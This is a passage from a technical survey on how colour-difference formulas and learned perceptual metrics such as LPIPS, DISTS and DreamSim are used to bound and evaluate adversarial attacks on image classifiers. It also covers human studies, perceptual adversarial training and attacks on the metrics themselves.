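CIEDE2000 also has three mathematical flaws, found by Sharma, Wu and Dalal, that make its score jump after an arbitrarily small change of colour. The largest jump comes from averaging the hues of the two colours. When the colours lie on exactly opposite sides of grey, two opposite hues are equally good averages, and a tiny change switches the formula from one to the other. In one of their test pairs, changing b* by 0.0001 raises the score from 7.1792 to 7.2195.

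They concluded that the jumps rule out gradient-based optimisation, which requires a smooth function. Zhao and his co-authors used gradient-based optimisation anyway, and their attacks succeeded on every image, probably because the jumps are small when colours are similar. For colours within 1 CIELAB unit of each other, the jump is smaller than 0.012, and two colours that close can lie on opposite sides of grey only if both are nearly grey. Within 5 units, the jump stays below 0.274. Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004) report in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations* that it grows sharply beyond that, and they advise using the formula only for small differences.

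Programming errors may matter more in practice. Sharma, Wu and Dalal found that several programs available online, some from reputable sources, computed CIEDE2000 wrongly but gave the right answers on all the official examples. The researchers published 34 test pairs to catch such mistakes.

### Large differences do not add up

A different problem would remain even if someone repaired the jumps. Since the nineteenth century, researchers have hoped to derive large colour differences by adding up small ones along a path between two colours, an idea that Brainard (2022) traces back at least to Hermann von Helmholtz. In mathematical terms, colours would form a Riemannian space. The rule for measuring small steps may vary from place to place in such a space, but the distance between two points is always the length of the shortest path. If colour B lies on the shortest path from A to C, then

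d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Roxana Bujack and her colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found in 2022 that people's judgements break this rule, because people see a large difference as smaller than the sum of the small differences that make it up. This effect, known as diminishing returns, cannot occur in a Riemannian space.

*Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (Stark, Turton and Bujack, 2025) extended that study's test from greys to two lines through CIELAB, one from green to pink and the other from blue to orange. Each of 755 participants saw 60 sets of three colours and chose which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. Their accuracy fell as the differences grew. On both lines, a model that scaled down large CIEDE2000 differences predicted the answers better than the unscaled formula did.

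Bujack suggested in 2022 that ordinary geometry might still work if a damping function shortened the long distances. The 2025 results are evidence against a single function for all colours, because the scaling that fitted one line predicted answers on the other less well. A correct formula would have to account for where the two colours lie in colour space as well as how far apart they are.

This matters when someone uses the formula to limit visible changes, because a change that scores 40 does not necessarily look twice as large as one that scores 20. It does not undermine a rule such as "a difference below 1 is invisible", which concerns only small differences.

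### Recolouring that nobody remarks on

Some attacks change colours far too much for the change to be invisible, and rely on the result looking natural. *ColorFool* (2020) requires that people see the shapes and layout of objects as before and that the colours "look natural". It calls such a perturbation unnoticeable, but the image only has to look genuine, which is a looser standard than the change being invisible.

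The attack first divides a picture into regions by what they show. According to *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020), it then picks new values of a* and b* at random. In regions where people expect certain colours, it picks them from a range that looks natural for that kind of object, and elsewhere from the whole range. It leaves lightness unchanged, so shading and outlines largely survive.

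Suppose it turns the white wall behind the bicycle pale green, changing a* from 0 to −20 and b* from 0 to 15 at a lightness of 95. The CIEDE2000 difference is about 19 at every pixel of the wall. If the wall fills a third of a 299 × 299 photograph, C₂ is about 3,260, or 57 times the PerC-AL average, although the picture still looks genuine.

ReColorAdv, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), applies one function to the whole picture instead of changing colours region by region, so all pixels of the same original colour receive the same new colour. This keeps a plain wall plain, whereas independent changes to each pixel would cover it in specks. A separate limit restricts how far the function may move each colour, using distance in CIELUV, a relative of CIELAB in which Euclidean distance also roughly matches perceived difference.

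A large colour difference over a whole wall is a good reason to reject a picture that an attacker needs to look identical to the original. But if the picture only needs to look genuine, a limit on colour difference excludes many acceptable pictures, and only ratings by people can show how many recoloured pictures pass as genuine. Changing the limit would not help, because the formula ignores what the colours belong to. A shift from white to pale green would get the same score on a horse as on a wall, even though a pale green horse would look fake.

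## Can distances computed from neural-network features stand in for human vision?

A neural network trained to recognise objects such as horses responds to what a picture shows, unlike a colour-difference formula. In 2018 researchers found that the internal values of these networks predict people's judgements of similarity better than older formulas do, and in 2020 other researchers used those values to define a set of admissible altered images.

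### How LPIPS works

A convolutional network, long the usual kind of image classifier, processes a picture in layers. Each layer produces a grid, usually coarser than the picture, with one number per channel at each position. Researchers call these numbers activations. Channels in the early layers respond to edges and colours, and those in later layers respond to larger patterns such as fur.

Zhang and colleagues used a four-step calculation to turn neural-network activations into a distance called learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS). Despite the name, a higher value means that two images are less alike.

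1. Pass both images through the same trained network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of channel values so that its length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, and multiply each channel's difference by a weight.
4. Square the results and add them up over the channels, take the average over all positions in the layer, and add up the layers.

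As a formula,

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers l of [ average over positions of ‖w_l ⊙ (y_l − y′_l)‖² ],

where y_l and y′_l are the scaled lists for the two images, w_l holds the weights for layer l, and ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

At a single position with three channels, the original picture might give (3, 4, 0), which becomes (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length 1. An altered picture that gives (6, 8, 0) scales to the same list, so its distance from the original is zero. One that gives (4, 3, 0) scales to (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the squared difference is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second channel's difference is multiplied by a weight of 0.5 instead of 1 before squaring, the total falls to 0.05.

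When all the weights are 1, each position contributes 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two images' lists of channel values at that position. LPIPS therefore measures how much the relative strengths of the channels have changed and ignores their overall strength.

### How well does it predict people's choices?

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements, most of them from the 2AFC test, in a dataset called BAPPS. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts and warping, along with flaws typical of images produced by 96 small networks built for the purpose. The dataset also includes the outputs of real programs that sharpen, colour or interpolate pictures. The researchers used small patches partly so that people would focus on fine detail rather than on what the picture showed.

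They scored each distance by how often its choices matched people's. If four out of five people choose the first patch, a distance that also selects the first patch scores 0.8 for that example. A person picked at random would score 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 on average. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) still uses this rule to test a new distance, with half credit for ties.

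| Distance | Average 2AFC score |
|---|---|
| L2 | 63.2% |
| SSIM | 63.1% |
| FSIM (hand-designed edge features) | 63.8% |
| VGG features | 67.0% |
| SqueezeNet features | 68.6% |
| AlexNet features | 68.9% |
| A person | 73.9% |

Random guessing would score 50%. SSIM does no better than L2 here, while AlexNet's features close about half the gap between L2's score and a person's. A distance could score higher than a typical person by always siding with the majority. In the example above, it would score 0.8 and the person 0.68.

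The networks in the table had learned only to classify photographs, and all their channel weights were 1. Fitting these weights to people's answers, which for VGG means choosing 1,472 numbers, raised the scores on the outputs of real programs by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Retraining the entire network on the answers raised the scores on artificial distortions but lowered them on the outputs of real programs. Most of the agreement with people therefore came from what the networks had already learned. Networks trained without labelled photographs, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, did about as well. Networks with random weights did much worse.

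Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that are better for classification also model perceived similarity better, but this has not held up for newer classifiers. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* cites a 2022 study that found the relationship could be negative, with more accurate networks agreeing less well with people on BAPPS. Replacing AlexNet with a modern classifier may therefore make LPIPS worse.

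### DISTS and DreamSim

People can attend to different kinds of similarity, so a distance fitted to their answers depends on which kind they were judging. LPIPS's weights reflect judgements about damage to small patches, and two later distances used other kinds of judgement.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity), which Keyan Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts SSIM to network features. For each channel, it compares the two images' average activations to measure similarity in texture, and uses the covariance between their activations to measure similarity in structure. These measures have the same form as SSIM's luminance term and its combined contrast-and-structure term. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights to match people's ratings of image quality and to score two samples of the same texture as alike. A lawn whose blades of grass have all moved can therefore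 score as close to the original. This tolerance suits an attacker whose picture only has to look genuine, but it is a fault under the strictest reading of "adversarial example", because someone comparing the two lawns could see that they differ.

Stephanie Fu, Netanel Tamir and colleagues introduced DreamSim in 2023 to compare whole pictures. They used an image generator to make sets of three related pictures, asked people which of two was more like the third, and kept about 20,000 sets on which the answers agreed. They then combined the features of three large vision models and adjusted them to match those answers. The pictures differed in layout, pose and the objects they showed, so DreamSim reflects a broader kind of similarity than LPIPS. For example, it should place two different bicycles in the same pose fairly close together. That is useful for finding similar photographs, but the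 human answers used to build DreamSim are little evidence of whether anyone can see a faint perturbation.

LPIPS, which compares the two images position by position in every layer, still has trouble with movement. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) describes earlier work in which training on slightly misaligned samples made a learned distance much less sensitive to misalignment. The paper identifies DISTS as the method most closely related to its own.

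### An admissible set built from features

To use LPIPS in place of the true perceptual distance d*, Laidlaw and colleagues take all the scaled activations, divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, and join everything into one long list, φ(x). Their neural perceptual threat model admits an altered image x′ if

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε.

This set is a ball in activation space, just as an L2 bound on pixels gives a ball in pixel space. Its main appeal over an Lp bound is that its shape in pixel space can be complicated and differ from picture to picture.

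They set all the weights to 1, so they need no human answers, and their distance is the square root of the one in the LPIPS formula above. Taking the root does not change which of two images is closer, but it changes what a threshold means, so a bound of 0.5 here corresponds to 0.25 in the original formula. As with SSIM, the root also makes the distance obey the triangle inequality.

For AlexNet, a distance of 0.5 means that the cosine between the two images' scaled lists averages 0.975 over the network's five layers, and a distance of 1 means that it averages 0.9. AlexNet's distances tend to be about twice as large as those from ResNet-50, a deeper network, so the same ε gives a different set of images for each network.

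### Searching inside the set

For an Lp norm, projected gradient descent has simple formulas for both the step that increases the classifier's error and the projection back onto the admissible set. Under an L∞ bound, the projection clips each value to its allowed range, and under an L2 bound, it shrinks the perturbation to the allowed length. With LPIPS, neither operation has such a formula, because a neural network computes the distance. The set of images within an LPIPS bound also may not be convex.

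The first of two attacks by Laidlaw and colleagues, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD), approximates both operations. For a small change δ, the change in the activations is roughly Jδ, where J is the table of rates at which each activation responds to each pixel value. The best step whose length in activations is at most η then points in the direction

(JᵀJ)⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the classifier's error. The inverse redirects the step towards changes that raise the error while barely moving the activations. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, JᵀJ would have more than 22 billion entries, so the program never writes it out. It finds an approximate answer with five rounds of the conjugate gradient method, which only needs the product of the matrix with a few chosen lists.

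If an altered image's distance from the original exceeds ε, there are two ways to bring it back within the limit. The first is to search along the straight line in pixel space between the two images. The distance is above ε at one end and zero at the other, so repeated halving finds a point where it equals ε, though this may not be the closest allowed image. The second is Newton's method, which uses the gradient of the distance to look for a nearby point and usually takes two or three steps. When the classifier and the distance use different networks, a PPGD step with ten halvings needs twenty forward and twenty backward passes, compared with one of each for ordinary projected gradient descent.

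The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It searches for the image that maximises

M(x′) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε),

where M is the classifier's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one. The penalty is zero inside the set and grows steadily outside it. The weight λ starts at 0.01, and the attack multiplies it by ten whenever a search ends outside the set, for up to five searches. If the image is still outside after the last one, the attack projects it back.

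As with C&W, the best λ differs from image to image. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* reports differences of orders of magnitude and proposes updating λ at every step, according to whether the image already fools the classifier. It applies this method to LPIPS as well as to CIEDE2000 and pixel norms.

The approximations affect how robust a classifier appears to be. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked the same defended network with PPGD, using AlexNet's distance and a bound of 0.5. The network's accuracy was 45.2% when the attack brought images back within the bound by halving, but only 28.7% when it used Newton's method. LPA with Newton's method reduced accuracy to 2.4%. All three attacks searched the same set of admissible images, so the first two figures mostly reflect the attacks' failure to find adversarial examples in that set.

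### What 14,000 answers from people show

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested whether LPIPS matches what people notice in adversarial images. Online participants saw an original and an altered version for one second each and said whether the two were the same or different. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, roughly five per pair.

The pairs came from five existing attack types and the two new ones, each at three strengths. Besides L∞ and L2 attacks, the existing types were JPEG attacks, which change the numbers that JPEG compression stores, StAdv, which moves pixels slightly so that shapes bend, and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. These are the shares of pairs that people called different:

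| Attack | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 steps out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| StAdv | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (LPIPS bound 0.25, 0.5 and 1) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (the same bounds) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Across all combinations of attack and strength, this share had a correlation of 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance of the pairs, computed with AlexNet. With few exceptions, people noticed attacks with larger LPIPS distances more often, even though the attacks altered pictures in very different ways. No single pixel norm could be expected to match human judgments across such varied attacks.

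An earlier version of the paper reported a different study, in which participants saw both pictures for two seconds and had to pick the unaltered one. The study collected about 37,000 answers covering twelve existing attack types as well as PPGD and LPA. The correlation for AlexNet was 0.84, which is still high but suggests that the figure of 0.94 depends somewhat on the task and the choice of attacks.

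A correlation between averages is also weak evidence that a threshold on LPIPS separates visible changes from invisible ones. Suppose an attack produces 100 pairs with an average distance of 0.5, and people call 25 of them different. Those 25 might be the pairs with the largest distances, so that some threshold would separate them perfectly. Or they might be spread at random over the whole range, and then no threshold would do better than chance. The averages, and therefore the correlation, would be the same in both cases. Other experiments address how often LPIPS agrees with people about individual pictures.

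Part of the correlation would also appear with almost any sensible distance. Within each attack type, a stronger attack changes the picture more, which raises both the LPIPS distance and the share of people who notice. The informative comparison is between attack types, and the test included only seven.

The two new attacks provide a more direct check, because both have an explicit LPIPS bound. At a bound of 0.5, people called 9% of the PPGD pairs different but 27% of the LPA pairs. PPGD's changes became about as noticeable as LPA's only when its bound was doubled to 1.0. Some of the gap may arise because an attack can stop short of its bound, which could have left PPGD's pictures closer to the originals on average. Either way, a bound of 0.5 admits many pictures that people can tell from their originals. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's successful images as imperceptible, which is hard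 to reconcile with the 27%.

People sometimes call identical pictures different. In the same-or-different test by Zhang and colleagues, 80% of the check pairs were identical, but people called only 70.4% of the check pairs the same, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different. If the later participants made this mistake equally often, the rates of 6% to 12% in the table are no higher than the rate for identical pictures would be, but the 27% rate is clearly higher.

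Viewing time also affects how many changes people notice. In this study, people saw each picture for one second and noticed 39% of the L∞ changes at 8/255, whereas Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed more than 80% of such changes in photographs of birds. Brief viewing makes an attacker's changes easier to miss, so a set calibrated on these answers may suit a hurried moderator better than someone who can study both pictures.

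### Can LPIPS put different attacks on one scale?

An L2 bound of 2 and an L∞ bound of 8/255 cannot be compared directly, but a distance that matched human vision would make them comparable. The correlation of 0.94 is encouraging for the attack types in the study, which did not include Wasserstein attacks. These attacks are bounded by the Wasserstein distance, a form of earth mover's distance that accounts for where brightness sits in the image. The bound limits how much brightness an attacker may move between pixels, and how far.

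appliedAI, a German AI institute, tested whether LPIPS could compare Wasserstein attacks with attacks that use an L∞ bound. It attacked a VGG-16 network on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. It also made decoys by taking the perturbation designed for one photograph and adding it to another, keeping only results that the network still labelled correctly. A decoy contains similar noise to an attack image but does not fool the network. If LPIPS measured only visible change, the institute reasoned, attack images and decoys should get similar scores.

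For the L∞ attack, the result depended on which network supplied the features. LPIPS based on VGG-16, the network under attack, gave the attack images higher scores than the decoys. With AlexNet, the gap between the two sets of scores shrank from 0.181 to 0.005. For the Wasserstein attacks, the scores of attack images and decoys differed clearly even when LPIPS used another network. appliedAI concluded that LPIPS cannot put Wasserstein attacks and other attacks on a common scale, and that researchers still need to ask people.

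The experiment itself involved no people, so it cannot show whether LPIPS or the comparison with decoys was at fault. A perturbation that shifts brightness along the edges of one photograph may look out of place in another, and the decoys may therefore have looked more or less altered than the attack images. One detail even counts in LPIPS's favour. With one of the Wasserstein attacks, the scores fell into two groups. When the researchers looked at examples, those scoring below about 0.2 were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and those in the higher group had very noticeable changes. The safest reading is that nobody has shown the scale to hold for this attack type. (Attackers can also target LPIPS directly, which is a more serious problem.)

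### Training against the perceptual set

Laidlaw and colleagues used their set for a defence as well. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) has the same two layers as ordinary adversarial training, with the pixel bound replaced:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ with ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ].

Someone using PAT must choose which network supplies φ. The externally bounded version uses a fixed network such as AlexNet, so the admissible set stays the same throughout training. The self-bounded version uses the classifier being trained, so the set changes whenever the classifier's parameters do. If the classifier's features become less sensitive to some alteration, the distance between altered images and their originals shrinks, and the set expands to include stronger versions of that alteration.

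A full LPA search for every training image would take too long, so PAT uses a faster version. This version raises λ from 1 to 10 during a single search and skips the final projection, so some training images end up outside the set. Even so, training on ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 of ImageNet's classes, took about five days on four graphics processors.

PAT was meant to protect a classifier against attacks that its makers had not anticipated. Training on several known attacks instead usually weakens the defence against each of them and does not protect against unknown ones. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore tested PAT on five attack types that it had not used in training, and counted a picture as correctly classified only if the classifier withstood all five.

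| Training on ImageNet-100 | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| L∞ adversarial training | 0.5% |
| L2 adversarial training | 12.3% |
| PAT | 32.5% |

The five attacks included L∞ and L2 attacks, so each of the other two networks had trained against one of the attacks in the test. PAT did better without that advantage. The result was striking at the time because ordinary adversarial training had usually failed against unfamiliar kinds of change.

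The result could be explained by the perceptual set containing all five attack types, but the evidence that it does is weaker than it looks. Laidlaw and colleagues show that LPA fooled a classifier on the test photographs that L2 and StAdv attacks had fooled it on, and on others too. Each of those photographs therefore has some misclassified version inside the LPIPS bound, but the L2 and StAdv versions themselves may lie outside it.

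On CIFAR-10, many of the test images were outside the bound used in training. The average test image was 0.88 from its original, measured by the features of a self-bounded PAT network trained with a bound of 0.5. For the version bounded by AlexNet, the average was 1.13 and the training bound was 1. PAT's protection therefore extended somewhat beyond the set it was trained on, partly because some training images had also exceeded the bound.

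The results were sensitive to the bound, ε. For self-bounded PAT on CIFAR-10, lowering ε from 0.5 to 0.4 reduced accuracy against the combined attacks from 21.9% to 4.9%. Keeping ε at 0.5 but projecting every training image back within the bound had almost the same effect, giving 5.8%. Raising the bound improves accuracy against attacks but reduces it on unaltered pictures. With AlexNet's distance, raising it from 0.7 to 1 increased accuracy against the combined attacks from 16.7% to 27.8% and reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 80.0% to 71.6%. The choice of ε therefore matters as much here as it does for pixel norms, and the human study does not establish which value to use.

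A wider bound may also explain why a PAT network on CIFAR-10 withstood StAdv attacks on 65% of pictures, more than the 54% for a network trained on those same attacks. When the researchers doubled the bound in the StAdv training, the StAdv-trained network reached 76%. PAT's advantage on that attack came from training on larger changes and did not require features that match human vision.

The most serious limit on the result is that robustness within one network's perceptual set is evidently a poor guide to robustness within another's. The PAT network that LPA reduced to 2.4% accuracy was attacked within an AlexNet distance of 0.5. It kept at least 39.6% accuracy under every version of the two attacks when its own features defined the distance, with the bound halved to allow for the difference in scale. If both sets were close to the set of changes that people cannot see, the two results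 should have been much more alike.

### Unseen attacks in 2025 and 2026

Laidlaw and colleagues presented PAT at the ICLR conference in 2021. Other researchers later improved its results on unfamiliar attacks by adding a penalty on how much a network's features vary under attack. More recent defences include purification, in which a generative model cleans a picture before the classifier labels it.

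*AMRM-Pure* (2026) proposes a purification method and compares several such methods on attacks they had not been tuned for. On CIFAR-10, under L2 changes of up to 1, the earlier method DiffPure was 60.8% accurate and ADBM, which had been tuned on L∞ attacks, was 63.3% accurate. The PAT networks scored 33% to 35% on the same dataset and bound. The comparison is rough, because the papers used different attacks and purification is harder to attack reliably, but it suggests considerable progress on this kind of change. Accuracy is still low on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, DiffPure was 27.5% accurate under the same L2 bound and 13.5% accurate under an L1 bound of 12.

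In these figures, "unseen" covers a narrower range of attacks than it did in 2021. *AMRM-Pure* uses the term for L1 and L2 attacks on defences tuned for L∞, and these attacks still limit the size of pixel changes. PAT was also tested on bent and recoloured pictures, which can lie far outside any small pixel bound. High scores on the newer test therefore do not show that a defence would beat PAT's 32.5% on the older one.

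*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests more broadly, using 23 types of perturbation on six datasets. It trains networks against L∞ changes and measures their robustness to attacks under other norms and to common kinds of image damage. Its deliberate attacks again use L1, L2 and L∞ bounds, and the paper acknowledges that a gap with the real world remains.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images and finds that robustness improves only logarithmically with the amount of data. Each equal gain in robustness therefore requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Careful selection of the images mattered more than their number, and some models trained on smaller, well-chosen collections were more robust than models trained on far larger ones.

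*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes a method that starts from a network with ordinary adversarial training and updates it whenever a new kind of attack appears. The developer therefore does not have to describe the whole admissible set in advance, whereas methods that train on several attacks together assume that the developer knows all of them beforehand. However, each new attack can succeed until someone notices it and retrains the network.

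## Can a learned perceptual distance itself be fooled?

LPIPS often takes its activations from AlexNet, one of the networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled in 2013. A classifier computes its label from its activations, so an invisible change that alters the label must also alter some activations, and therefore the distance. Researchers want a distance that matches human vision so that they can tell when a classifier has mislabelled a picture that looks unchanged. If the distance comes from a network with the same weakness, they need another standard to check it, and if that standard is a second network, it would need checking too.

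A distance can place two pictures far apart although they look alike, in which case staying within a bound on the distance is not necessary for looking the same. It can also place two pictures close together although they look different, in which case staying within the bound is not sufficient. Each error needs its own test, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### Pictures that look alike but score far apart

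In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested for the first error on BAPPS, the 2AFC dataset behind LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 cases in which all five people had chosen the same distorted patch as closer to the reference. They then altered the patch that the metric ranked as closer, step by step, until the metric ranked it as less similar than the other patch. If people cannot see the alteration, their choice should stay the same, so a reversal in the metric's ranking counts as a failure.

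The main attack, projected gradient descent, could change each pixel value by at most about 4 out of 255. A second attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores. The table's reversal rates cover the cases in which the metric agreed with people before the attack. The last column gives, as a share of all cases, those in which the metric agreed with people and the main attack failed to reverse its judgment.

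| Distance | Agreed with people | Reversed by gradient attack | Reversed by one pixel | Right before and after gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% | 61% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% | 38% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% | 20% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 88% | 66% | 11% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% | 72% |

LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 did, but far fewer of its rankings survived the attack. When two patches are almost equally far from the reference, a small change can reverse their ranking under any distance. Such near ties may explain L2's 24%, since L2 contains no network to exploit. A second dataset helps separate near ties from real fragility, because Ghildyal and Liu chose cases from it in which more than 85% of people preferred the same picture. At 256 × 256 pixels, the gradient attack reversed 6% of L2's rankings and 4% of those from DISTS, but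 73% of those from LPIPS. DISTS also uses a neural network, so the weakness depends partly on how a distance combines the network's activations.

Ghildyal and Liu judged whether the changes were invisible by their average size and by looking at the pictures themselves. The changes made by the gradient attack on LPIPS were plausibly invisible, since the root-mean-square change was about 1.3 steps. Invisibility is more doubtful for the one-pixel attack. In their printed example, the root-mean-square change is 1.38 steps, but only one pixel out of 4,096 changed. If its three colours changed equally, each moved by about 88 steps.

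An attacker who does not know which metric a system uses can design altered images to fool a different metric and try them on the system. Ghildyal and Liu slightly warped image patches to reverse LPIPS's rankings, kept 2,726 whose changes they could not see, and tested them on other metrics. The patches reversed 4% of L2's correct rankings, 6% of DISTS's, and 31% of those from PIM, a learned metric that tolerates small shifts.

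Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tested two attacks on LPIPS. The first changed the distorted patches by up to 8/255 and lowered the 2AFC score by up to 15 percentage points. This attack was probably weak, since the reversals above were a stronger effect and needed changes only half as large. The second altered photographs to push their activations as far as possible from those of the originals. With an L∞ bound of 0.05, nearly every picture in the ImageNet-100 validation set ended up more than 0.5 from its original, a distance at which they expected people to notice a change. They call the changes nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and most people in Redgrave and Czajka's study could spot changes of 8/255. LPIPS may therefore have been right to score some of these pictures as different.

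The evidence against DreamSim is clearer. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered 500 ImageNet photographs, limiting each change to an L2 norm of 1. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about two-thirds of a step on the 0–255 scale. The average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy rose from 0 to about 0.6. For several of the photographs, they also found a plainly different photograph at about the same distance from the original as the altered copy. No threshold on DreamSim can admit such an altered copy and exclude the different photograph.

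Combining three networks did little to protect DreamSim. On NIGHTS, the dataset of human similarity judgments used to train it, an attack with an L2 bound of 1 cut DreamSim's accuracy from 96% to 17%. Two of its networks did better under attack when used alone, with DINO keeping 59% accuracy and OpenCLIP 42%. An attacker can raise a combined distance by concentrating on whichever component is easiest to change.

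None of these tests had people confirm that the changes were invisible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) did so in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, but they attacked a different kind of score, from models that rate how good a single picture looks with no original for comparison. For each of four models and twelve starting pictures, they made altered versions at 32 settings of the attack. Fifteen people saw each version and its starting picture for one second each and said whether the two looked different. Among the versions that people failed to tell apart 75% of the time, the researchers kept the one that most changed the model's rating.

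Before the attack, the models' ratings had rank correlations of about 0.9 or more with people's ratings. With the altered pictures included, the correlations fell to between −0.18 and 0.24. Each correlation is based on only 24 pictures, but the drop is too large to dismiss. One of the four models uses hand-designed statistics instead of a neural network, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks. Pictures altered to fool one model rarely fooled the others.

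Zhang, Li and colleagues used L∞, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS to keep the changes small, but did not trust any of them to determine whether a change was invisible. They warn that even a model built to predict just-noticeable differences may have its own adversarial examples. Experiments can avoid this problem by having people make the final check, but this is impractical for adversarial training, which would need people to judge every altered training image.

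### Pictures that score close but look different

Ghildyal and Liu also ran their attack in reverse. They made small changes to the patch that everyone had judged less similar to the reference until LPIPS ranked it as the closer one. This succeeded in 60% of the cases where LPIPS had initially agreed with people.

An older method looks for such failures without starting from a list of distortions. In maximum differentiation, which Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed, a computer makes pictures on which two models disagree as much as possible. Let f₁ and f₂ be two measures of quality and x₀ a starting picture. The program searches for a pair x and y that

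maximises f₁(x) − f₁(y), subject to f₂(x) = f₂(y) = f₂(x₀).

The second model, f₂, thus gives x and y the same score, while the first, f₁, gives them scores as far apart as possible. If people see a large difference in quality between them, f₂ has missed a difference that f₁ captures, but if people can hardly tell them apart, f₁ overstates the difference. The program then swaps the models' roles and makes a second pair. The better model is the one whose best and worst pictures people can more easily tell apart.

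Wang and colleagues carried out one half of this procedure in 2004, when they searched for versions of the boat photograph that varied in SSIM at a fixed mean squared error. In a conference talk, Wang and Simoncelli (2005) reported an early trial with five people and left a full experiment with more pictures for future work.

*Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* contrasts maximum differentiation with ordinary psychophysics, which compares models by how well they fit thousands of separate measurements. Maximum differentiation can decide between two models in a single visual experiment. It also finds failures that a fixed test set may lack, because it searches for images on which the models disagree. But it only ranks the models, so the better one may still be far from human vision.

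*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) applies a related idea to changes near the threshold of visibility. It uses a model's responses to calculate which small change to a picture should be easiest to notice and which should be hardest. Under a simple assumption about noise in the responses, these changes are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, in the notation used for PPGD, with the largest and smallest eigenvalues. An experimenter then measures how strong each change must be before people notice it. If people notice both at about the same strength, the model's predictions about human sensitivity are wrong.

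Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but the system responds to them in the same way. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for image classifiers as follows:

1. Record the network's activations for a photograph at a chosen layer.
2. Start again from random noise and adjust the pixels until the activations at that layer nearly match.
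3. Check that the network gives the result the same label as the photograph.
4. Show the result to people and ask which of 16 categories it belongs to.

In a network that processes a picture layer by layer, two pictures that match at one layer also match at every later layer. Feather and colleagues asked people for a category because asking whether two pictures looked the same would be too strict a test for a model of recognition, since people might notice a difference that has no bearing on what the picture shows. A metamer that people cannot recognise would also fail the stricter test.

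In all ten standard networks tested first, human recognition of the metamers fell from layer to layer and was close to chance at the last layers. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, although the network confidently assigned them to the original class. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

DreamSim is more exposed to this problem than LPIPS because it compares the networks' final outputs, where the problem is worst. LPIPS also compares early layers. An image that matches the original's activations in those layers stays close to the original, so a noise image is unlikely to get an LPIPS distance near zero. Combining networks should also help, because a small total distance requires a small distance in every component. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised a network's metamers best when other networks also recognised them, which suggests that much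 of the error is specific to each network.

### Three repairs

R-LPIPS retrains the channel weights of LPIPS on BAPPS and leaves AlexNet unchanged. At each step, an attack alters one of the two distorted patches within an L∞ or L2 bound, and training adjusts the weights so that the distance still predicts which patch people judged closer to the original. On distortions produced by small networks, the L∞ attack at 8/255 lowered LPIPS's score from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. On traditional distortions such as noise and blur, R-LPIPS scored almost four points lower than LPIPS even without an attack. The R-LPIPS paper acknowledges that adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

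R-LPIPS was much less robust in a later test. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, altered the reference picture, which affects both of the distances being compared. With a bound of only 4/255, they reduced the accuracy of R-LPIPS on BAPPS to 7%.

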